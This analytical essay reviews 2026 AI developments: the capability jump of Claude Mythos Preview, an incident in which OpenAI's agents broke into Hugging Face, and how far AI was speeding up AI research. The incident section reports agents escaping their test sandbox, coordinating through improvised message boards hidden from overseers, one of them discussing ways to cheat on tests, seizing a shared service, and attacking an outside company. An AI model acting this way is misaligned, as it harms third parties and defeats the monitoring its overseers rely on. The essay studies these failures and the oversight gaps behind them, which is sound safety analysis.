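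A larger model would also explain the jump. Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models, bigger than Opus, and speculation that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining. The suggested amount of computing power, about 10²⁷ operations, is roughly what the industry's long-run trend implies for 2026. Anthropic's earlier models may have been below that trend, in which case one large model would have brought the company back to it. People inside the company would have found such a jump unusually easy to foresee. The executives who approved the spending could have used a scaling law to estimate the model's loss before training began, though not its hacking ability. But Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, and the forecaster found no reliable figures for recent models.

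Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that people overrate language models, thought the model's gains were narrow. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes him as saying, "It's tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence." Marcus added that the model was not even better at biology than its predecessor. He was nearly right about that. On two of Anthropic's biology tests, the score rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, though on a third it rose from 0.48 to 0.57.

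Marcus's word "tuned" contradicts Anthropic's claim that it had not trained for cyber ability, and neither side has offered evidence that settles this. Ramez Naam gave the sceptical reading some support by converting Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's public scale, on which Mythos Preview looks less exceptional. The forecaster found that at least one older model in Naam's chart did not match its public score, so the conversion may contain errors. Marcus was also answering a different question, since a model can fall far short of general intelligence and still be five months ahead of trend.

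Later models are evidence against a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7 scored only about 1 point above Anthropic's earlier trend line, within the margin of error. It came out too soon to have benefited much from any research that Mythos Preview sped up. But if a new training method that worked on models of any size had caused the jump, Anthropic would probably have used it on Opus 4.7, which should then have jumped too. Opus 4.7's ordinary score is consistent with Mythos Preview having jumped because it was larger.

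Mythos 5 followed in June, two months after Mythos Preview, with a gain in cyber ability that Epoch AI describes as modest. On the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Cyber ability grew more slowly than the fastest rate in Anthropic's analysis, which would have produced a second leap as large as the first in those two months. The Mythos models stayed ahead of the Opus models, but their lead grew far more slowly than in early 2026.

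The cyber results are also hard to reconcile with the view that there was no real jump, because Epoch AI's whole interval for Mythos Preview lies above the trend and AISI found the same with different tests. These models' results best fit a single step up, followed by progress at roughly the old pace, and a larger model is the simplest explanation for the step. But OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's analysis, so more than one company may have found a better way to train models at about that time.

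## The Hugging Face incident, July 2026: employees warned and the company was unprepared

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI knew that its models were good at breaking into computer systems and was testing how good they were. In July, AI agents under test left the isolated environment OpenAI was running them in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI took a week to discover the breach. Two employees had complained to executives months earlier about how the company monitored its tests, and staff had twice seen agents get around their restrictions before July. The breach still surprised OpenAI as an organisation because it had not prepared for one.

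### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The emails became public a month later in a New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which DT Next reprinted.

| When | What staff wrote or saw | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees write that OpenAI is not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Top executives | The tests go ahead |
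| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team | Agents go on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call responders | The evaluation continues |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software service | Responders and their leaders | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes tests on 7 July |
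| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face discloses a break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to the agents | Responders, then the whole company | OpenAI stops the tests and admits responsibility on 21 July |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then learned that it was responsible. An alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure led to the discovery.

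*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the technical report, raises the possibility that OpenAI would never have noticed the attack if its agents had attacked only Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have eventually learned of it from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the address of an OpenAI server.

### What the emails warned of

The two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw messages from the exchange. It relied on the word of the employees, whom it did not name, for its report that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

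Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster". He neither confirmed nor denied the exchange in the remarks the Times printed.

Going by the published description, the employees pointed to a missing safeguard but did not predict that agents would escape or attack anyone. Such a warning is less impressive than predicting the event, but it is often more useful, because executives can act on it without believing a particular account of what will go wrong.

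The employees were right about the gap. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought and flagged misconduct. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations from which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

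That estimate may be too favourable. During its investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved in the incident, so the June version might have caught less. Someone would also have had to act on an alert, and on 27 June nobody stopped the evaluation.

The employees probably weren't thinking of the model that did most of the damage, since they wrote months before the breach and OpenAI trained that model with reinforcement learning in May and June. The company never intended to release it, so a release date would have been a poor reason to hurry its tests. The executives' argument makes more sense for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. But the safeguard was missing for both models.

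Acting on the emails would have taken some computing power and perhaps caused some delay. OpenAI was already using the monitors elsewhere, so it did not have to invent anything. It has since required them for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If the company could run the monitors in August, it probably could have run them in the spring, although the executives could not have known then how serious the consequences of not using them would be.

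### Other warnings, about other dangers

OpenAI's leaders had also heard many warnings that would not have helped them foresee this event. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had complained to executives and the board since before ChatGPT. The staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's secrets. An executive who had taken every complaint seriously would have expected people to steal secrets and might have restricted access to the company's code, which would have done little to contain an agent in a test.

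These complaints are evidence about OpenAI's general attitude to security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", which resembles the reply the two employees received. Elana Widmann, another spokesperson, answered that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a warning that sounds much closer to the event but describes a different failure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that for months he had raised the concern that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". As he describes it, he was warning of a time when the monitors run but find nothing intelligible. In this incident, investigators could read the agents' thinking, and the agents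 had written quite openly about their plans, but OpenAI hadn't been running the monitors. The Times did not name the two employees who sent the emails, so outsiders can't tell whether Korbak was one of them.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak around the start of October, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak believes he was dismissed for raising concerns. He says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the incident. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

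OpenAI has not published the details, so the dispute remains unresolved. The three dismissed employees wrote in a letter that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). If they are right, OpenAI will receive fewer warnings in future, even if it had good grounds for all three dismissals.

### The staff who saw it happening

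The people who noticed the agents in late May and on 27 June were observing the behaviour itself, so they did not need to foresee it.

OpenAI says that an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, along with unauthorized internet access. It has not said who was on the team or what they did about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises this as saying that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. That goes somewhat further than the technical report, which says that one team saw the access but doesn't say that the team understood how the agents had gained it. The people in charge of the response in July did not know about the message board.

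The team could not have inferred from these sightings alone that Hugging Face was in danger, but OpenAI's records contained other clues that it was. On 13 May an agent used an exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face's website. On 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the events of 26 May led to the breach, and it isn't clear that anyone noticed them at the time. Anyone who read those logs in May would have known that agents were getting out and that some had gone to Hugging Face.

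A monitoring tool had reported suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network, and by 27 June responders had traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They had also established that the evaluation's agents were using a shared software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

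This warning was the most specific and would have been the easiest to act on. After the outage in July, OpenAI paused its hacking tests for about two days. After the breach, it shut them down on 20 July, and some of its research had still not resumed on 26 August, 37 days later. Counting only lost time, a two-day pause in June would have been worthwhile if it had at least about a 5% chance (2 in 37) of preventing the longer one. Counting the harm to Hugging Face and the investigations that followed would lower that threshold.

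A pause in June would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI paused for two days in July, but by 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

Outside critics have focused on the decision to continue testing. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called it reckless to continue after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. The criticism is fair to the company as a whole, but it may be unfair to the people on call, who may not have heard about the sighting in May or had clear authority to halt a colleague's experiment. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they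 can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, anyone who wanted to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alarm was false, provided that OpenAI's system had rated the alert severe enough.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. In the technical report, it conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the shorter post it wrote "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out the discrepancy. The difference matters because by writing "should", OpenAI admits that somebody failed to do what the company ought to expect of them, and not only that the information was there.

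The difference may matter in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. His claim doesn't depend on any employee having predicted the attack, since a careful company might have foreseen something that nobody at OpenAI did.

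In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' conduct to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. But OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Not every unsolved task is impossible, but anyone who checked the model's training and the evaluation's past results could have known beforehand that a persistent, cooperative model would get stuck on many tasks.

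The messages are the most likely to have been unexpected, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But in May the team had already seen an agent using the board.

Outside reviewers could not check how OpenAI handled the early warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. The sightings of May and June both fell outside it. A commenter on the copy of the findings posted for discussion (*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*) complained that the reviewers had to keep to seven set questions and could not ask how the activity arose. Another replied that OpenAI had at least invited the reviewers back twice when their data proved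 insufficient. What is known about the warnings therefore still comes from OpenAI and from employees who spoke anonymously.

### Wohlstetter: signals among noise

Historians and sociologists have studied how organisations overlook what some of their members know, and three of their explanations can be tested against this timeline.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She called evidence of a particular danger a "signal" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise." She concluded that American officials had plenty of signals but far more noise. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu for the exact locations of ships in Pearl Harbor. The message looks unmistakable in hindsight,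 but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports. Secrecy made the problem worse because few people saw the decoded messages and no one had all the signals.

Wohlstetter's explanation fits the sighting in May. One team knew about the message board, and different people dealt with the outage six weeks later. To someone who knew about both, the outage would have looked much more like the work of cooperating agents. The explanation also fits the long series of complaints about security, in which a remark about unmonitored tests would have been one worry among many. Hindsight bias makes the relevant complaint stand out and makes it easy to forget how many others the executives were hearing.

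The signal-and-noise explanation works less well for 27 June. By then the responders had separated the signal from the noise and correctly described what the agents were doing, but they did not interpret it as alarming. Wohlstetter describes a similar failure on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, when radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland. The responders also had an innocent explanation available. ExploitGym is meant to make models hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, so this is a guess, but it would explain how competent people could understand the activity and still let it continue.

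### Turner: the long build-up

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied official inquiries into accidents in a 1976 article and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster usually follows what he called an incubation period, months or years in which events accumulate that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards. Either nobody knows of these events, or those who do don't fully understand them. Then something sets off the disaster and exposes the mistaken belief.

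OpenAI's mistaken belief was that agents in separate tests were isolated from the internet and from each other. The incubation period lasted about nine weeks, starting in early May, when an agent that could not reach a file first tried to get around the restrictions. OpenAI says the "significance of the inter-agent communication activity" was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage, which is very close to Turner's wording.

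Turner also noticed that organisations often deal with a well-defined problem, which he called a decoy, and overlook a vaguer and more dangerous one behind it. In 1968 an express train hit a huge road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon, in the English Midlands. People involved in the journey had worried about the load coming too close to the overhead electric cables. They had thought much less about whether such a slow vehicle could clear the crossing before a train arrived.

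On 5 July, responders faced a broken service and clear evidence that an intruder had taken control of it. They removed stolen credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. This was good security work, and the rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. But the responders treated the agents as ordinary intruders and only cut off their access. They did not ask why models in different tests had been pooling their discoveries, and the same models resumed work on 7 July.

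Turner's cases also include organisations that brushed aside complaints from outsiders. Local people in the Welsh village of Aberfan had complained for years about a colliery waste tip before it slid onto the village in 1966, killing 144 people. An exchange at OpenAI gives this part of his account some support. In July a security company, Hacktron, told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, responded that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to the Times. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The exchange is evidence only of how some people at OpenAI received bad news, because Hacktron had found a different weakness and listening sooner would not have stopped the agents.

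Turner's explanation applies less easily to the emails, because the two employees understood the monitoring gap well enough to describe it and told people who had the power to close it.

### Vaughan: deviations that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets after the rubber seals failed in the cold. The original design did not allow for any gas damage to the seals, but it had first occurred in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The engineers analysed the damage, decided that enough safety margin remained, and accepted it. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the damage seemed a little more normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*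 (1996).

OpenAI's timeline shows that staff saw agents break the rules in late May and again on 27 June, and that work continued both times. On 5 July responders found a much worse problem, fixed it and resumed work within two days. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to reach the internet and was basically content with that, so it didn't consider failed attempts worth anyone's attention.

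But the deviations at NASA became normal over more than four years, as largely the same engineers repeatedly reviewed the same joint. Six weeks is a short time for standards to shift. Different people may also have seen the board in May and in June, in which case each group saw it only once and couldn't have gotten used to it.

The normalisation may have happened earlier and more widely. Researchers have known for at least a decade that models trained with rewards will cheat to get them, and OpenAI's own post cites the old example of a program that learned to collect points in a boat race instead of finishing it. Most such cheating is harmless, so someone who has seen hundreds of models take shortcuts may well regard an agent that leaves notes for other agents as one more curiosity. If the staff reacted this way to the alert of 27 June, they were following a habit that had formed over years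 across the whole field.

Vaughan also challenged a popular explanation of the Challenger disaster, that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, the pressure to launch had long influenced what engineers and managers considered an acceptable risk, and most of them believed on the night before the launch that they were following the rules. Critics of OpenAI have offered an explanation much like the one she rejected. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, summed up the Times article as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos".

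The executives' reply lends Marcus some support, because they gave the schedule as their reason. Whether they were gambling depends on how likely they thought an escape was, and the published parts of the exchange don't show that. If they believed the test environment was sealed, they would have seen monitoring as an extra precaution that could wait, and made a serious mistake without thinking they were taking a risk. The full emails might settle the question, particularly if the employees explained what unmonitored agents could do.

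Vaughan's other main idea, structural secrecy, takes less guesswork to apply here. An organisation's division into teams and ranks can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. Responders at OpenAI knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders of the incident response did not. No one has suggested that the responders concealed it. They had closed the matter as not requiring action, so they had no reason to inform their superiors.

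The failures probably had different causes. Turner best explains the repairs in July, and Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy explains why knowledge of the board stayed with the people who had found it. Wohlstetter's duty officer is the closest match for the responders on 27 June. The response to the emails is the hardest to excuse in any of these ways, because a warning about the relevant safeguard reached the right people.

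### Anthropic and the other companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns for AI safety, told the Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and careless training. He said its competitors were not much better.

According to Hindustan Times, some researchers at Anthropic initially took the incident as proof that their own way of developing products was safer. Before the end of July, Anthropic disclosed attacks that its own agents had made through an accidentally open internet connection. In September it reported another case of unauthorised access to an outside system. Meta and Google have also said that their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests, and the Times reports that the companies did not know about it at the time.

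Anthropic's researchers had treated the absence of known breaches as evidence that there were none. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard anybody has looked. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agents have broken into somebody's system, and it would notice a break-in 20% of the time without a special search. If it has noticed nothing, the probability of a break-in falls only to 44%. If it had instead done a careful search that would find 95% of break-ins, and found none, the probability would fall to about 5%.

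Anthropic's failure was of a different kind from OpenAI's. *Hindustan Times* describes a faulty test setup and mentions no warning that staff had overlooked. Anthropic could have prevented the attacks by checking the connection, without forecasting how capable its models would become.

METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of these incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. With shared records, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had something to compare with the activity they found on 27 June.

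OpenAI's investigation was large, but it appears to have missed another message board that OpenAI's agents had set up in May on an obscure German wiki. Outside researchers reported the board in early September, days after OpenAI published its findings. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the board held roughly 18,000 messages, some of them about ways to cheat on the agents' tests. Anyone on the internet could have read them.

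## AI research automation in 2026: disagreement inside the same companies

In the second half of 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Leaders of both companies had written in June that their models might soon help build their own successors. By November, outside researchers with access to Anthropic's internal data estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Staff disagreed about how much the models helped them, and they differed widely on whether the acceleration had surprised them.

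### What insiders said under their own names

Hindustan Times described the June announcements. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) relayed the posts by Aidan Clark and Jacob Coxon. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quoted Dario Amodei's essay, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced Sam McCandlish's statement.

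| Date in 2026 | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic officials, in a company essay | Anthropic is on a path towards AI that improves itself, and the world needs a way to slow or pause development |
| June, within a week | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, and a global body should ultimately be able to help slow development |
| 8 September | Aidan Clark, vice-president of research, OpenAI | "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast" |
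| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, researcher, on resigning from Anthropic | Both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | The industry should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" |
| September | Evan Hubinger, alignment lead, Anthropic | Development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" |
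| 5 November | Sam McCandlish, co-founder, Anthropic | AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to state exactly |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, OpenAI | AI companies should agree on limits, measured partly by loss |

None of these statements shows what the speaker had expected. Clark's comes closest, because "for the first time" records a change in his view. But he was asking whether the pace was wise, and he added that he was not sure. Someone who had predicted the pace correctly could still begin to doubt that it was wise once the consequences became concrete.

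Coxon did not claim to be surprised either. Answering questions after he resigned, he said that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, was "on track so far". He disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

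Many of the other named statements from those weeks were also about danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a one percent better chance of survival. Paul Christiano, who had given an AI an 8% chance of olympiad gold, now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, Mother Jones reported. A person can hold any of these views without having misjudged how fast models would improve.

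The June essay is better evidence of foresight. Anthropic described three possible futures in it, according to the news site gentic.news. The company thought progress was least likely to stall and likely to continue through compounding efficiency gains, with people still setting the direction. In the third future, AI builds its successors by itself. Anthropic therefore expected further acceleration at least five months before METR measured it, although it gave no rate that anyone could check.

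McCandlish's statement supports this. He wrote in November that Anthropic had begun arranging METR's study earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". He wrote this after the fact, but METR's staff had started work at the company on 12 August, and Anthropic would have had little reason to invite them unless it expected there to be something to measure.

By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Unlike the people in the table, he was comparing progress with his own earlier forecast. His remark is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose unreleased models he could not use, but it shows that insiders can also overestimate the pace of progress.

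### The calls to slow down

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. Altman and Amodei also promised to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation. Altman called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

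These calls don't necessarily mean that progress had outrun the companies' plans, since someone who had foreseen the acceleration would have had as much reason to ask for a slower pace as someone who had not. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic had asked in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause development. OpenAI's leaders had said something similar within days.

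The executives' motives are also in dispute. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its June essay three days after filing confidentially for the sale, and OpenAI announced its own filing on the day Altman and Pachocki's post appeared. President Trump suggested that something other than safety motivated the calls, and some sceptics thought the companies had financial reasons to delay going public. One could also suspect the companies of promoting their share sales, since saying that a product is about to improve itself makes it sound valuable.

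The companies' actions are harder to dismiss as marketing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow time for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A delay costs money, so Anthropic's shows that its leaders took the risk seriously by then, though it doesn't show when they began to expect it.

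### Who was "shocked"

On 24 November, Mills wrote in Axios that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had "shocked researchers". That was her summary of what anonymous sources told her, and she quotes none of them saying they were shocked. *Hindustan Times* likewise wrote "much faster than expected" without attributing the phrase to anyone or saying whose expectation it meant.

Both reporters may have summarised their sources accurately. Mills's examples of recent achievements include proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of other mathematical statements. Those results might have astonished researchers even if they thought the general pace was roughly what they had predicted.

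CNN also spoke to anonymous staff in September, and Slashdot quotes part of its report. One employee said fear of what AI could do kept them up at night. A researcher who had recently left another company said most people in the field would see some chance of AI killing everyone. Neither said progress had come sooner than they expected.

Anonymous sources also select themselves. If 20% of a company's researchers were shocked, and they were three times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter, they would make up 43% of the reporter's sources. Even a careful journalist could then overestimate how common shock was at the company.

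### How much of the research Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research its models do. It sorted tasks by Claude's role, and defined Claude as "leading" a task if it does most of the work under human supervision. Claude led less than 1% of tasks in February and 26% in August.

Inc. Russia reported further figures from a letter that the heads of the British institute AISI sent to the prime minister at the end of November. According to the letter, AI was already substantially involved in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, but the company had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher's agents did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

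The chief weakness of Anthropic's measure is that the company's own models made the ratings, and a model might overstate what another version of itself had done. But a constant error can't explain the increase. If the rater had wrongly counted 2% of all tasks as led by Claude, the February figure would have been at least about 2%, and it was under 1%.

A rating error that grew as Claude did more of the work could explain part of it. By August there were probably many more tasks in which Claude did nearly half of the work, and these are the easiest to misjudge. Suppose Claude really led 16% of tasks and did slightly less than half of the work in another 50%. If the rater counted one in five of those borderline tasks as led by Claude, it would report 26%. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

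The threshold may also make the rise look more sudden than the underlying change was, as all-or-nothing scoring does on benchmarks. Suppose Claude's share of the work varies across tasks in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the average share is 25%, Claude does more than half of the work in only 0.6% of tasks. If the average rises to 43.5%, it does so in 26% of them. Under these assumptions, the published measure would have jumped between February and August even if the average had risen steadily.

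Even an accurate figure would not measure how much faster the company works. Claude might lead many small tasks and few important ones. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Also, when one part of a job speeds up, the slower parts still limit the overall pace, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

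### What staff said about their own productivity

Anthropic has also repeatedly asked its employees how much the models help them. @IT's *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開* describes a study from August 2025. Gentic.news reports the result of a March 2026 poll, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers two later rounds of answers.

| When | Who answered | Reported gain |
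|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | about 50% more productive |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times the output (median) |
| mid-2026 | staff using Mythos 5 | about 6 times as productive |
| October 2026 | staff using the best unreleased model | about 12 times as productive (average) |

Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but they should have been improving much faster than that if AI had made the company twelve times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR called the October answers very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

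Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of the work in a research project twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project runs only about twice as fast (it takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time). The employee who does the accelerated part would honestly report a factor of twelve, while a colleague who waits for experiments to finish might report almost no change.

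Counting output also tends to overstate progress toward the next model. In the 2025 study, 27% of the work Claude assisted with consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have started, many of them minor improvements. Those tasks add to an employee's output even if they don't bring the next model closer.

METR (2026) had already criticised another Anthropic survey in May, in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own past research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The October polls are therefore better evidence that staff felt a growing benefit than of how large it was.

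### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration were lower and more tentative. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but one that had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

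Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling by September either. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

METR published its findings on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had held some fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI inside the company. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which Mythos Preview had stood out in April. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

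Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

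Judging by the models Anthropic had released, Mythos Preview could have been a single jump in April, followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that this explanation no longer fits once METR adds the unreleased models, which raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had finished training three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. An employee who could see their scores therefore had evidence of a lasting acceleration that nobody outside the company had.

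The doubling is not settled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later growth, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also said that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration.

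The index also consists of tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Naam raises this objection to benchmark forecasts in general. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has not published comparable data on its own agents, so it is unclear whether the objection holds for Anthropic.

Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from fully checking METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

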